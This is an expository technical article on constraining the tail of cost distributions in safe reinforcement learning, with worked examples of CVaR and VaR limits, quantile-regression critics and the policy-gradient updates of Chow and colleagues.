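# Policy gradients under CVaR and quantile constraints in distributional reinforcement learning

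## Why limit the tail of a cost distribution, and the tools this needs

Reinforcement learning trains a software agent by trial and error. The agent acts, its environment returns a numerical reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agent's policy (the rule that assigns probabilities to actions in each situation) to increase the reward. Safe reinforcement learning also assigns a numerical cost to collisions, excess speed or anything else the designer wants to avoid. Most methods then limit the mean cost of an episode, which is one run of the task from start to finish.

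A policy with a cost of 0 in 90 of 100 episodes and 100 in the other ten has a mean cost of 10, which satisfies a limit of 25. But the worst tenth of its episodes average 100, four times the limit. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives this example. Standard algorithms produce policies with such tails on a common benchmark.

When costs cannot be negative, a limit on the mean also bounds the tail, but loosely. With a mean of 25, the worst tenth of episodes can average 250, or the worst hundredth 2,500, if all other episodes cost nothing. Lowering the mean limit to 2.5 would keep the worst tenth's average at or below 25, but it would also rule out a policy that costs 20 in every episode and so never exceeds 25. Limiting the worst tenth's average to 25 directly would allow that policy and still rule out any whose worst tenth averages more.

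In *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic*, Yang, Simão and colleagues (2022) consider a limit on mean cost hazardous for a robot that must never break equipment or harm people. Among the policies that meet the limit, training selects the one with more reward, even if its costs vary widely and a slightly less rewarding policy has steady costs. A maze in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* by McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025) shows the same problem. The short route earns more reward and has a lower mean cost, but a guard occasionally appears there and pushes the cost far above the limit. The long route has a fixed cost within the limit. A designer worried about the guard would want the long route, but no limit on the mean will select it over the short one.

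### The constrained decision process and its Lagrangian

The standard formal model is the constrained Markov decision process. It consists of states s, actions a, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state s′ from the current state and action, a reward r(s, a), a cost c(s, a), a distribution over starting states, and a cost limit d. Over an episode the rewards add up to the reward return R and the costs to the cost return C:

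R = Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ),  C = Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight; γ = 1 gives plain totals. R and C are random because the policy and the environment both involve chance. The usual problem is to maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ d.

With few states and a known transition rule, linear programming solves this exactly. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, trace the theory to a 1999 book by Eitan Altman, who showed that such finite problems have an optimal policy that ignores the clock but may have to randomise between actions. Robots have too many states for this, and their designers seldom know the transition rule. There, most algorithms fold the limit into the objective. With θ for the policy parameters (usually the weights of a neural network), the Lagrangian is

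L(θ, λ) = E[R] − λ(E[C] − d),  λ ≥ 0

The multiplier λ is a price on cost. For any fixed λ the problem turns back into ordinary reinforcement learning with the penalised reward r − λc at each step. The algorithm improves the policy for the current price, then adjusts the price with a small step size η, and repeats:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(E[C] − d))

The multiplier λ rises when the mean cost exceeds the limit and falls when the mean cost is below it. In practice, the expectations are estimated by critics, which are networks that predict future reward or cost from a state and an action. *SGPC* (2026) describes the common cycle: train a reward critic and a cost critic, move the policy towards actions with high predicted reward minus λ times predicted cost, then update λ.

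This alternation does not always settle. The Lagrange multiplier adjusts to violations after they happen, so the cost can swing above and below the limit. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists slow progress, sensitivity to the two step sizes and oscillation near the constraint boundary as known problems. One common remedy, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits to Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, borrows from control engineering and makes the multiplier also respond to the current gap between the cost and its limit, and to how fast that gap changes.

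A steadier multiplier would not help in the opening example. The mean cost there is below the limit (E[C] − d = 10 − 25 = −15), so each update lowers the multiplier, even though one episode in ten has a cost of four times the limit. As Tetteh and Fleming point out, two policies with the same mean cost produce the same violation, even if their costs are spread differently.

A tail statistic is harder to constrain than the mean. The mean of a sum is the sum of the means, so an algorithm can account for cost at each step by using the penalised reward r − λc. Tail statistics do not add up this way. Whether a cost of 5 at some step affects the worst tenth of episodes depends on what else happens in that episode.

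### The policy gradient

To improve a policy, the algorithm needs the derivative of its objective with respect to θ. The obstacle is that θ affects the return only through chance: it changes how likely each episode is. The score-function policy gradient, for which Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, cite a 1992 paper by Williams, deals with this as follows:

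∇E[R] = E[ R · Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ; θ) ]

Here π(a | s; θ) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s, and ∇ is the derivative with respect to θ. The mean return is a sum over episodes of probability times return, and the derivative of a probability p is p times the derivative of log p. An episode's probability is the product of a starting probability, the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum. Only the policy's terms in that sum depend on θ. The other terms have zero derivative, so the agent can estimate the gradient without a model of the environment. It runs some episodes, multiplies each episode's return by the summed derivatives of its action log-probabilities, and averages the results.

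Suppose a policy with a single parameter θ chooses a risky route with probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶿ) and a safe route otherwise. The derivative of the log-probability is 1 − p for the risky route and −p for the safe one. If the routes earn rewards of 10 and 6 and p = ½, the gradient is ½ · 10 · ½ − ½ · 6 · ½ = 1, so θ rises and the risky route becomes likelier. If the risky route also has a mean cost of 10, the safe route has no cost, and the penalty weight is λ = 0.5, the risky route's penalised return is 5. The gradient becomes −0.25, and the policy shifts towards the safe route. Because the penalty depends only on the mean cost, the gradient is the same whether the risky route costs 10 every time or 100 one time in ten.

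Single-episode estimates are noisy, so most modern algorithms replace the raw return with an advantage, which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average behaviour in that state. For constrained problems, they use the reward advantage minus λ times the cost advantage. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that this adds little code to PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm.

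In the derivation, R can be any function of the episode, not just a sum of rewards, as long as θ does not appear in that function. The same method therefore applies to any tail statistic that can be written as the mean of such a function.

### Quantiles, VaR and CVaR

The quantile function of the cost return is

F⁻¹(u) = the smallest z such that P(C ≤ z) ≥ u

The quantile function F⁻¹(u) gives the cost that a fraction u of episodes does not exceed. In the opening example, F⁻¹(u) is 0 for every u up to 0.9 and 100 above that.

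Choose a tail fraction ε, the share of worst episodes that the constraint concerns. The value at risk (VaR) is the quantile at which that tail begins, and the conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average of the quantile function over the tail:

VaR = F⁻¹(1 − ε)

CVaR = (1/ε) ∫ F⁻¹(u) du,  with u running from 1 − ε to 1

At ε = 1 the CVaR is the ordinary mean, and it approaches the worst possible cost as ε shrinks. In the example with ε = 0.1, the integral covers u from 0.9 to 1, where the quantile function equals 100, so CVaR = (1/0.1) · 0.1 · 100 = 100. To estimate CVaR from 100 recorded episodes, Tetteh and Fleming sort the costs and average the ten largest.

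Notation varies between papers. Chow and colleagues write α for 1 − ε, Tetteh and Fleming write α for ε, and McCarthy and colleagues use α for both.

The integral is awkward to optimise directly, because its lower end, the VaR, moves whenever the policy changes. A formula from finance avoids the difficulty. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, proved that

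CVaR = min over ν of { ν + E[(C − ν)⁺]/ε }

where (x)⁺ means x if x is positive and 0 otherwise, and ν is an auxiliary number, the VaR variable. To see why this works, differentiate the expression in ν. The slope is 1 − P(C > ν)/ε, which is negative while more than a fraction ε of episodes cost more than ν and positive once fewer do. The minimum therefore lies where the worst ε of episodes begin, at the VaR. With ν equal to the VaR, E[(C − ν)⁺]/ε is the average amount by which the worst ε of episodes exceed the VaR, and adding the VaR back gives their average cost.

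On the opening example with ε = 0.1, the two definitions agree. For any ν between 0 and 100, only the costly tenth of episodes exceeds ν, so the expression is ν + 0.1 · (100 − ν)/0.1 = 100. Above 100 it equals ν, which is larger. Below 0 it equals 100 − 9ν, which is larger too. The minimum is 100, as before, but every ν from 0 to 100 attains it. Rockafellar and Uryasev identify the VaR as the left end of this interval, here 0. Other tail fractions give the same policy different numbers:

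| Tail fraction ε | VaR | CVaR | ν at the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 100 | anything from 0 to 100 |
| 0.05 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

At ε = 0.2, the tail contains the ten costly episodes and ten with zero cost, so the CVaR is 50. As ε drops below 0.1, the VaR jumps from 0 to 100, while the CVaR changes continuously.

The 1999 proof assumes a cost distribution without jumps. The later paper *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* extends the theory to discrete costs, which matter in reinforcement learning because the cost of an episode is often a count of violations. Yang and colleagues and McCarthy and colleagues both define CVaR as the mean of all costs at or above the VaR. This is correct for continuous costs but can fail for discrete ones. In the opening example at ε = 0.1, the VaR is 0 and every episode costs at least 0, so the rule gives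 the plain mean, 10, instead of 100. Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008) warn against this error in *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization*. When many outcomes are exactly at the VaR, the correct calculation counts only enough of them to fill the tail. The integral and the minimum formula both do this automatically.

Because the quantile function never decreases, its average over the tail is at least its value where the tail begins. So CVaR is never below VaR. And a VaR limit is a probability limit in another form: F⁻¹(1 − ε) ≤ d holds exactly when P(C ≤ d) ≥ 1 − ε, or

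P(C > d) ≤ ε

A policy with CVaR ≤ d therefore also exceeds d in at most a fraction ε of its episodes, but a policy that meets this probability limit can have a CVaR above d. At ε = 0.1 and d = 25, the example policy exceeds d in exactly a tenth of its episodes, which the probability limit allows, yet its CVaR is 100. If the cost of those episodes rose from 100 to a million, the VaR would still be 0.

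Whether that indifference is a fault depends on the application. Chow and colleagues find VaR useful where there is a well-defined failure, such as a robot hitting an obstacle. If all failures are about equally bad, their probability is what counts. Sarykalin and colleagues add that VaR estimates are more stable than CVaR estimates, and that VaR may do better on new data when the model of the extreme tail is poor, because VaR disregards that tail. CVaR is the better choice when the size of the damage matters and the designer can estimate it. The damage is hard to estimate for a learning agent, which must start avoiding disasters after seeing only a few.

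For optimisation, the minimum formula has a practical advantage: apart from ν itself it contains only an expectation. It fits into the Lagrangian directly:

L(θ, ν, λ) = E[R] − λ( ν + E[(C − ν)⁺]/ε − d )

The algorithm now adjusts ν along with the policy and the multiplier. Chow and colleagues show that the resulting problem is equivalent to the original. For any ν, the formula gives a value at least as large as the true CVaR, so a policy that meets the limit for some ν also meets the true CVaR limit. Conversely, a policy that meets the true limit satisfies the new constraint when ν equals its VaR. In finance the formula often makes the entire problem convex, so any local minimum is also global. With a neural network policy, the expression is still convex in ν but generally not in θ, so one should expect local optima at best. Because (C − ν)⁺ is a function of the episode, the score-function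 method applies to it, and the next section derives the resulting gradient.

### Critics that learn quantiles

We can estimate the tail from finished episodes, as above, but only a fraction ε of them fall in it. Many of the methods below instead train a distributional cost critic, which predicts the whole distribution Z(s, a) of future cost after action a in state s, as a set of quantiles. An ordinary cost critic predicts only the mean of this distribution. Researchers developed the technique for rewards in video games, but it also applies to costs, with c in place of r.

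It starts from the distributional Bellman equation:

Z(s, a) has the same distribution as c(s, a) + γZ(s′, a′)

The future cost from here is the cost of this step plus the discounted future cost from the next state s′ and the policy's next action a′. Suppose the critic outputs N quantile estimates q₁, …, q_N at the fractions u₁, …, u_N. After one observed step, the critic's own estimates at (s′, a′) supply N target values, c + γqⱼ(s′, a′), and training moves each qᵢ(s, a) towards the right quantile of those targets. Each pair has an error

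δᵢⱼ = c + γqⱼ(s′, a′) − qᵢ(s, a)

A squared error would pull every estimate to the mean. The quantile regression loss is lopsided:

ρᵤ(δ) = u · δ if δ ≥ 0,  (1 − u) · |δ| if δ < 0

The quantile regression loss weights the error by u when the estimate is too low and by 1 − u when it is too high. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* (Dabney, Rowland and colleagues, 2017) gives this formula, although its sentence describing the formula swaps the two weights. Each sampled target y moves the estimate q by η(u − 1) if y lies below q and by ηu otherwise. The average movement is η(u − P(y < q)), which is zero when a fraction u of the targets lies below the estimate.

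Suppose a quantile estimate for the 90/10 costs starts at 50. For u = 0.95, the nine samples in ten that cost 0 push it down with weight 0.05, and the one in ten that costs 100 pushes it up with weight 0.95. The net drift is −0.045 + 0.095 = +0.05, so the estimate climbs to 100, the correct 0.95-quantile. For u = 0.85, the drift is −0.135 + 0.085 = −0.05, so the estimate falls to 0, the correct 0.85-quantile.

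The plain loss has a kink at zero: its slope stays the same size however small the error. Dabney and colleagues suspected that this could hamper neural networks, and also tried a Huber version, which is quadratic for errors up to a threshold κ and linear beyond:

ρᵤ(δ) = |u − 1{δ < 0}| · H(δ)/κ,  H(δ) = δ²/2 if |δ| ≤ κ,  κ(|δ| − κ/2) otherwise

The symbol 1{δ < 0} is 1 when δ is negative and 0 otherwise. (The 2017 paper omits the division by κ, which only rescales the loss.) On 57 Atari games, the Huber version with κ = 1 reached a median score of 211% of human level, compared with 199% for the plain loss and 178% for C51, the leading earlier distributional method. The smoothing moves the minimiser slightly away from the quantile. In the 90/10 example with u = 0.95 and κ = 1, the minimiser is about 99.5 instead of 100, which is harmless unless κ is large compared with typical costs.

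Their algorithm, QR-DQN, fixes the fractions in advance. It divides the range from 0 to 1 into N equal slices and learns the quantile at the middle of each, with N = 200 on Atari. Dabney and colleagues proved that, for a fixed policy, one exact Bellman update followed by reduction to N quantiles shrinks the largest gap between any two candidate quantile functions to at most γ times its size before the update. Repeated updates therefore converge to a single approximate answer, though the proof does not cover neural networks. The researchers also compared learned distributions with 1,000 simulated runs in a small windy gridworld, and the distance between the two fell during training. The Atari scores measure how well an agent plays, so they do not establish how accurately its critic estimates the tail.

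*Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* by Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues (2018) introduced the successor, IQN. Its network takes the fraction u as an extra input and returns F⁻¹(u). Training draws new random fractions for the estimates and the targets, and about eight of each gave most of the long-run benefit. To estimate CVaR, the algorithm samples u only from the bad tail and averages the outputs. For rewards, where the bad tail is the low one, u lies between 0 and ε; for costs, it lies between 1 − ε and 1. With QR-DQN, one estimates the CVaR of costs by averaging the quantiles whose fractions exceed 1 − ε.

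A critic with fixed fractions cannot represent events below a certain probability. With N = 200, the highest fraction is 0.9975. Suppose an action has one chance in 1,000 of an immediate cost of 10,000 and otherwise costs nothing. All 200 quantiles are then 0, and so is the CVaR computed from them, although the true CVaR at ε = 0.1 is 0.001 · 10,000/0.1 = 100. IQN has no such limit in principle, since it sometimes draws fractions above 0.999. But it does so only once in a thousand draws on average, and its accuracy at those fractions depends on the size of the network and the amount of training.

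Neither design forces the quantiles to be in increasing order. A network may put the 0.95 quantile below the 0.90 quantile, which is impossible in a real distribution, and a tail average built on such outputs is suspect. *Quantile Q-Learning* (2025) mentions later variants that enforce the order. The quantiles also describe only the randomness of the environment and the policy, which the IQN paper stresses is distinct from uncertainty about the estimate itself. A critic trained on little data can therefore output a narrow distribution that is wrong.

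Finally, the critic estimates the distribution of the cost still to come from a given state and action. The CVaR of this remaining cost (per-state CVaR) is a different quantity from the CVaR of the whole episode's cost (trajectory-level CVaR), except at the first step, before any cost has accrued. If an episode has already cost 24 and will certainly cost 10 more, the per-state CVaR is 10, well within a limit of 25, but the episode's total cost will be 34.

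## The exact gradient from sampled trajectories

Chow and colleagues worked out how to adjust all three variables of the CVaR Lagrangian from recorded episodes: the policy parameters θ, the VaR variable ν and the multiplier λ. They also gave a proof that the resulting algorithm converges. Their paper minimises a cost instead of maximising a reward, and writes β for d. The Lagrangian, as before, is

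L(θ, ν, λ) = E[R] − λ( ν + E[(C − ν)⁺]/ε − d )

The algorithm looks for a saddle point, where no small change in θ or ν raises L and no change in λ lowers it. Since the CVaR formula enters L with a minus sign, the ν that maximizes L for any positive λ is the VaR of the current policy.

### A risky action

A small constructed example lets the reader check every formula by hand. An agent makes one choice per episode. With probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶿ) it takes a risky action, which earns a reward of 1 and, with probability 0.2, has a cost of 100. Otherwise it takes a safe action with zero reward and zero cost. The tail fraction is ε = 0.1.

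An episode costs 100 with probability 0.2p and 0 otherwise. Up to p = 0.5, all the costly episodes fit into the worst tenth of episodes and zero-cost episodes fill the rest of it, so the CVaR is 100 · 0.2p/0.1 = 200p. Above p = 0.5, costly episodes fill the whole tail and the CVaR stays at 100. Since the derivative of p with respect to θ is p(1 − p), the derivative of the CVaR is 200p(1 − p) below p = 0.5 and 0 above it.

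| p | Probability of a cost of 100 | VaR | CVaR | Slope of CVaR in θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0 | 20 | 18 |
| 0.3 | 0.06 | 0 | 60 | 42 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0 | 100 | 50 to the left, 0 to the right |
| 0.8 | 0.16 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

A correct gradient formula must give 42 at p = 0.3.

### The three derivatives

Write g for the score of an episode, the sum Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ; θ) from the policy-gradient formula. The derivatives of the Lagrangian are then

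∇L in θ = E[R g] − (λ/ε) E[(C − ν)⁺ g]

∂L/∂ν = −λ( 1 − P(C ≥ ν)/ε )

∂L/∂λ = −( ν + E[(C − ν)⁺]/ε − d )

The derivative in λ is minus the constraint violation, as it was for a limit on the mean. The derivative in ν is −λ times the slope of the CVaR formula from the previous section. If several episodes have cost exactly ν, the Lagrangian has a kink there, and the expression gives the slope just to the left of it. The derivative in θ, for a fixed ν, is the ordinary policy gradient with R − λ(C − ν)⁺/ε in place of the return.

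But the VaR itself depends on the policy. When θ changes, the best ν changes too, and the θ-derivative above disregards this. To see why that is legitimate, write h(θ, ν) for the expression ν + E[(C − ν)⁺]/ε and ν*(θ) for the ν that minimises it. The chain rule gives

∇CVaR = ∂h/∂θ + (∂h/∂ν) · ∇ν*(θ)

At a smooth minimum ∂h/∂ν is zero, so the second term disappears, however fast the VaR moves. Economists know this result as the envelope theorem, and the name suggests a picture that does not need ν* to be smooth. For any fixed ν, the curve h(θ, ν) lies on or above the CVaR curve, because the CVaR is the minimum over ν. If ν is the VaR of the current policy, the two curves touch at the current θ. Two smooth curves that touch without crossing have the same slope there. The gradient of the CVaR is therefore

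∇CVaR = (1/ε) E[(C − VaR)⁺ g]

In the example at p = 0.3, the VaR is 0, and only risky episodes with a cost of 100 contribute. These episodes have probability 0.06 and a score of 1 − p = 0.7, so the formula gives 0.06 · 100 · 0.7/0.1 = 42.

*Policy Gradient for Coherent Risk Measures* (Tamar, Chow and colleagues, 2015) uses the envelope theorem to derive gradients for coherent risk measures, of which CVaR is the best known. A coherent risk measure satisfies four conditions, including that diversifying must not increase the risk and that doubling every cost must double it. The derivation also covers discrete costs, which an earlier proof had excluded. But the paper's printed formula for CVaR averages (C − VaR) g over the episodes that cost more than the VaR, which matches the expression above only if those episodes make up exactly a fraction ε. In the example, the fraction is 0.06, and the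 printed formula gives 100 · 0.7 = 70. Dividing by ε instead, as the paper does in an intermediate step, gives the correct 42. *Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Convex Risk Measures* (2021) applies the same theorem to risk measures that an agent evaluates afresh at every step.

The touching-curves argument works only where the CVaR curve has a single slope. At p = 0.5, the costs are those of the 90/10 example in the previous section, where every ν from 0 to 100 minimises the formula. The corresponding gradients, (100 − ν) · 0.5, range from 50 down to 0. The CVaR curve has a corner at p = 0.5, with slope 50 on its left and 0 on its right. *Fine-Tuning Generative Models for Extreme Events via CVaR-Penalized Wasserstein Gradient Flows* (2026) proves the general rule that CVaR has a two-sided derivative for every admissible change of the distribution exactly when a single ν attains the minimum.

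### The same gradient from the quantile function

The definition of CVaR as an average of quantiles leads to the same formula by a different route. Let F(z) = P(C ≤ z) be the distribution function of the cost, and suppose for now that the cost is continuous with density f. The quantile z = F⁻¹(u) satisfies F(z) = u. A change in θ changes F, so z has to move to keep the two sides equal. Differentiating both sides in θ gives

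∇F(z) + f(z) · ∇F⁻¹(u) = 0,  so  ∇F⁻¹(u) = −∇F(z)/f(z)

If a policy change makes costs below z less likely, ∇F(z) is negative and the quantile rises. It rises more where the density is low, because it must move further to cover the same probability. *Differential Quantile-Based Sensitivity in Discontinuous Models* (2023) uses the same step to find how the VaR of a model's output responds to its inputs. The density in the denominator makes the gradient of a single quantile awkward to estimate, which is a problem for methods that constrain one quantile.

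For CVaR the density cancels. Average the quantile gradients over the tail, with u running from 1 − ε to 1, and change the variable from u to z. Since u = F(z), a small step du equals f(z) dz, and

∇CVaR = −(1/ε) ∫ ∇F(z)/f(z) · f(z) dz = −(1/ε) ∫ ∇F(z) dz,  with z running from the VaR upwards

F(z) is the mean of the indicator 1{C ≤ z} over episodes with cost C, so the score-function method gives ∇F(z) = E[1{C ≤ z} g]. Because probabilities sum to one, g has mean zero over all episodes, and ∇F(z) also equals −E[1{C > z} g]. Integrating 1{C > z} over all z above the VaR gives (C − VaR)⁺, so the CVaR gradient is (1/ε) E[(C − VaR)⁺ g], as before.

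The example has no density, since its costs are either 0 or 100, but the integral over z still works. For z between 0 and 100, F(z) = 1 − 0.2p, and its derivative with respect to θ is −0.2 · 0.21 = −0.042 when p = 0.3. The integral from 0 to 100 is −4.2, and multiplying by −1/0.1 gives 42. A small change in θ leaves almost every quantile at 0 or 100. The CVaR changes because the jump between them, at u = 0.94, moves left as θ increases, so more of the tail costs 100.

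Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024) note in *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* that the quantile integral and the minimum formula lead to similar updates. The practical difference is how an algorithm obtains the VaR. Chow and colleagues track it with the running variable ν. Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2014), in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*, sort each batch of episodes and read the VaR off the sorted list. Their method needs no learning rate for ν, but it uses the same episodes to estimate the VaR and the gradient, which biases the gradient estimate. They prove that the bias shrinks at least as fast as 1/√N for N episodes. The batches must therefore grow during training for the algorithm to converge, but they can grow slowly. With step size 1/i at update i, a batch of (log i)⁴ episodes is enough, or about 2,300 episodes at the thousandth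 update.

Tamar, Glassner and Mannor also explain why the VaR has to be subtracted from the cost. In the policy gradient for a mean, one can subtract any constant from the return to reduce noise, because the mean of g is zero. Within the tail the mean of g is usually not zero, so the choice of constant changes the result. In the risky-action example at p = 0.8, every episode in the worst tenth costs 100 and has score 0.2, so averaging C · g over the tail gives 20. The true slope is 0, because taking the risky action more often cannot make the worst tenth any worse.

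In their own example, the reward is normally distributed with mean θ and standard deviation 1, and the tail is the worst half. The CVaR of the reward then rises one for one with θ. Without the subtraction, the estimate tends to 1 − θ√(2/π). It is negative for θ above about 1.25, so an algorithm trying to raise the CVaR would lower it. (The paper prints this term with the opposite sign, which moves the reversal to θ below −1.25.)

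### Three update rules at three speeds

In each round, the algorithm of Chow and colleagues runs N episodes with the current policy and records the reward return Rⱼ, the cost return Cⱼ and the score gⱼ of each. With n for the number of episodes that cost at least ν, the updates are

ν ← ν − η₁ λ( 1 − n/(εN) )

θ ← θ + η₂ · (1/N) Σⱼ gⱼ( Rⱼ − λ(Cⱼ − ν)⁺/ε )

λ ← λ + η₃( ν + (1/(εN)) Σⱼ (Cⱼ − ν)⁺ − d )

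The variable ν rises while more than a fraction ε of the episodes have a cost of at least ν, and falls otherwise. The policy update penalises an episode only for the part of its cost above ν, but multiplies that part by 1/ε. Take λ = 0.005 and ν = 0 in the risky-action example. A risky episode then has a penalised return of 1 if nothing goes wrong and 1 − 0.005 · 100/0.1 = −4 if something does. The average is 0.8 · 1 − 0.2 · 4 = 0, the same as for the safe action. The policy gradient is therefore zero at this λ, which matches the gradient formula's result of 0.21 − 0.005 · 42 = 0.

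After each update, the algorithm moves any value outside its preset range back to the nearest allowed value. The range for λ is 0 to λmax. If λ settles at λmax, the algorithm doubles λmax and continues.

Because of the factor λ in the first rule, ν stops moving when λ is 0. The λ-update may then use an outdated ν, which, apart from sampling error, can only overstate the CVaR. If the overstated value exceeds d, λ becomes positive and ν starts moving again.

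The step sizes η₁, η₂ and η₃ all shrink during training. Each must have an infinite sum over all rounds, so that the iterates can move any distance, and a finite sum of squares, so that the sampling noise averages out. The ratios η₂/η₁ and η₃/η₂ must also tend to zero. In round k, one could use η₁ = k^(−0.6), η₂ = k^(−0.8) and η₃ = 1/k.

With this separation, the slower variables are almost constant while the faster ones converge. For nearly fixed θ and λ, the formula is convex in ν, so ν converges to the VaR of the current policy. The policy update can then treat ν as equal to the VaR, which is the condition for its step to follow the true CVaR gradient. Finally, λ changes slowly enough for the policy to converge to a local optimum for each of its values.

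The step sizes separate slowly. With those just suggested, η₁ is only 16 times η₂ after a million rounds. Tamar, Glassner and Mannor made this complaint about an earlier method by Borkar and Jain, which has three learning speeds and is only as fast as its slowest variable.

### What the convergence theorem covers

Chow and colleagues' theorem states that the policies converge almost surely, that is, with probability one, to a locally optimal policy for the CVaR-constrained problem. It makes the following assumptions:

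- The decision process has finitely many states and actions, and every policy ends every episode within some fixed number of steps.
- The action probabilities are continuously differentiable in θ, and their derivatives do not change abruptly.
- At least one policy meets the CVaR limit with room to spare.
- The step sizes satisfy the conditions above.

The proof first approximates the noisy updates by smooth paths in continuous time, which the updates approach as the step sizes shrink. It then shows that L always moves in the right direction along each variable's path, so the path converges to a stationary point. Finally, it shows that this point is a local saddle point if λ ends below its ceiling. At a saddle point the policy stays within the limit, and λ is positive only if the policy is exactly at the limit.

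The theorem concerns the limit of infinitely many updates. It gives no rate of convergence and does not bound the costs during training, when the agent has to run policies that exceed the cost limit to learn which ones exceed it.

The proof also has gaps, as the risky-action example shows even though it satisfies the assumptions about the decision process. One step requires the VaR to change continuously with θ, at a bounded rate. But with finitely many states, actions and steps, an episode's cost can take only finitely many values, so the VaR either stays constant or jumps. In the example, it jumps from 0 to 100 at p = 0.5.

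The ceiling on λ causes more trouble. Chow and colleagues acknowledge that λ can get stuck at λmax while the policy still violates the limit. They argue that doubling λmax always fixes this, because λ can grow without bound only if no policy meets the limit. The example contradicts this argument when d = 20 and training starts at p = 0.8. Once ν has settled at 100, no episode costs more than ν, so the penalty vanishes for every λ. The reward then pushes p towards 1 while λ keeps growing, even though any policy with p ≤ 0.1 would meet the limit. The guarantee therefore holds for runs that avoid such flat stretches of the CVaR curve. A later section shows that these stretches are common early in training.

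### Adding the remaining allowance to the state

The algorithm described so far learns only from complete episodes, and the scores of long episodes are noisy. A critic would reduce this noise, but the penalty λ(C − ν)⁺/ε depends on the total cost of the episode, which cannot be inferred from the current state.

Chow and colleagues solve this by adding one number to the state, an idea they take from work by Bäuerle and Ott on CVaR in decision processes. Call it the remaining allowance b. It starts at ν, and each step's cost reduces it:

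b₀ = ν,  bₜ₊₁ = (bₜ − cₜ)/γ

Dividing by γ offsets the discounting, so b measures the allowance in the units of the current step. When the episode ends after T steps, the agent receives a final reward of −λ(−b_T)⁺/ε, which is negative if it has exceeded the allowance. Discounted back to the start, this reward equals −λ(C − ν)⁺/ε. The objective is now a sum of per-step rewards, as in ordinary reinforcement learning, and a critic V(s, b) can learn it one step at a time.

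Suppose that ν = 30, γ = 1 and ε = 0.1. An episode that has accumulated a cost of 24 has an allowance of 6. If it then incurs a further cost of 10, the allowance ends at −4 and the episode receives a penalty of 40λ. If the same cost of 10 follows a cost of only 5, the allowance ends at 15 and there is no penalty. The constraint still applies to the cost of the whole episode (trajectory-level CVaR), even though the agent learns step by step.

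The allowance also enlarges the set of policies the agent can learn. Unlike a limit on the mean, a CVaR limit may require a policy that depends on the time and the cost so far as well as the current state. For instance, the policy might take risks while the allowance is large and avoid them once it is nearly gone. The episode-based algorithm, as Chow and colleagues present it, searches only among policies that ignore the time and the cost so far. The actor-critic version, in which an actor chooses the actions and a critic evaluates them, gives the actor b as an input.

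At each step, the critic computes the error δ = r + γV(s′, b′) − V(s, b), the amount by which the outcome was better than predicted. The actor then moves θ in the direction δ · ∇ log π(a | s, b; θ). ν can be updated in two ways. The first uses the critic at every step to compare V(s₀, ν + Δ) with V(s₀, ν − Δ), the predicted values of starting with slightly more and slightly less allowance. The second updates ν only at the end of each episode, based on whether the allowance has run out. In both variants, the critic updates fastest and the multiplier slowest, so there are now four update speeds.

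The convergence theorem for this version needs stronger assumptions. The critic's error must shrink to zero, which Chow and colleagues' critic, a weighted sum of preset features, cannot achieve in general. The states must also be sampled from a discounted distribution that gives early steps more weight, and running the policy does not produce that distribution. Chow and colleagues leave a proof for ordinary sampling to future work.

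The same construction handles a limit on the probability of a high cost, P(C ≥ d) ≤ ε. The allowance starts at d, the final penalty is a flat λ if the allowance has run out, and ν is not needed. In the risky-action example with d = 20, this probability is 0.2p, and its slope in θ is 0.2p(1 − p). At p = 0.8 the slope is 0.032, so a large enough λ pushes the policy to lower p, whereas the CVaR gradient gives no signal there.

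### Buying at the right moment

In Chow and colleagues' first experiment, a buyer must decide when to purchase a good. The price starts at 1. At each step it doubles with probability 0.65 and halves with probability 0.35. The buyer either accepts the current price or pays 0.1 to wait, for at most 20 steps, with a discount factor of 0.95. The same total is both the objective and the constrained cost. The tail fraction is ε = 0.05 and the limit is d = 3.

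The policies use 1,024 features of the price and time, and N is 500,000 episodes. At ε = 0.05, 25,000 of them are in the tail. Collecting that many is easy in a simulator but infeasible on a physical robot. After training, each policy ran for 10,000 test episodes.

| Method | Mean cost | Standard deviation | CVaR | VaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Episode-based, no limit | 1.177 | 1.065 | 4.464 | 4.005 |
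| Episode-based, CVaR limit | 1.997 | 0.060 | 2.000 | 2.000 |
| Episode-based, probability limit | 1.994 | 0.121 | 2.058 | 2.000 |
| Actor-critic, no limit | 1.113 | 0.607 | 3.331 | 3.220 |
| Actor-critic, CVaR limit, ν updated every step | 1.326 | 0.322 | 2.145 | 1.283 |
| Actor-critic, CVaR limit, ν updated every episode | 1.343 | 0.346 | 2.208 | 1.290 |
| Actor-critic, probability limit | 1.817 | 0.753 | 4.006 | 2.300 |

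Without a limit, both methods exceed a CVaR of 3. All three policies trained with a CVaR limit meet it, but the limit raises mean cost by 70% for the episode-based policy and by about 20% for the actor-critic policies. The policy in the last row exceeds a cost of 3 in fewer than one episode in twenty, as its limit requires, but the worst twentieth of its episodes have an average cost of 4, which would violate the CVaR limit.

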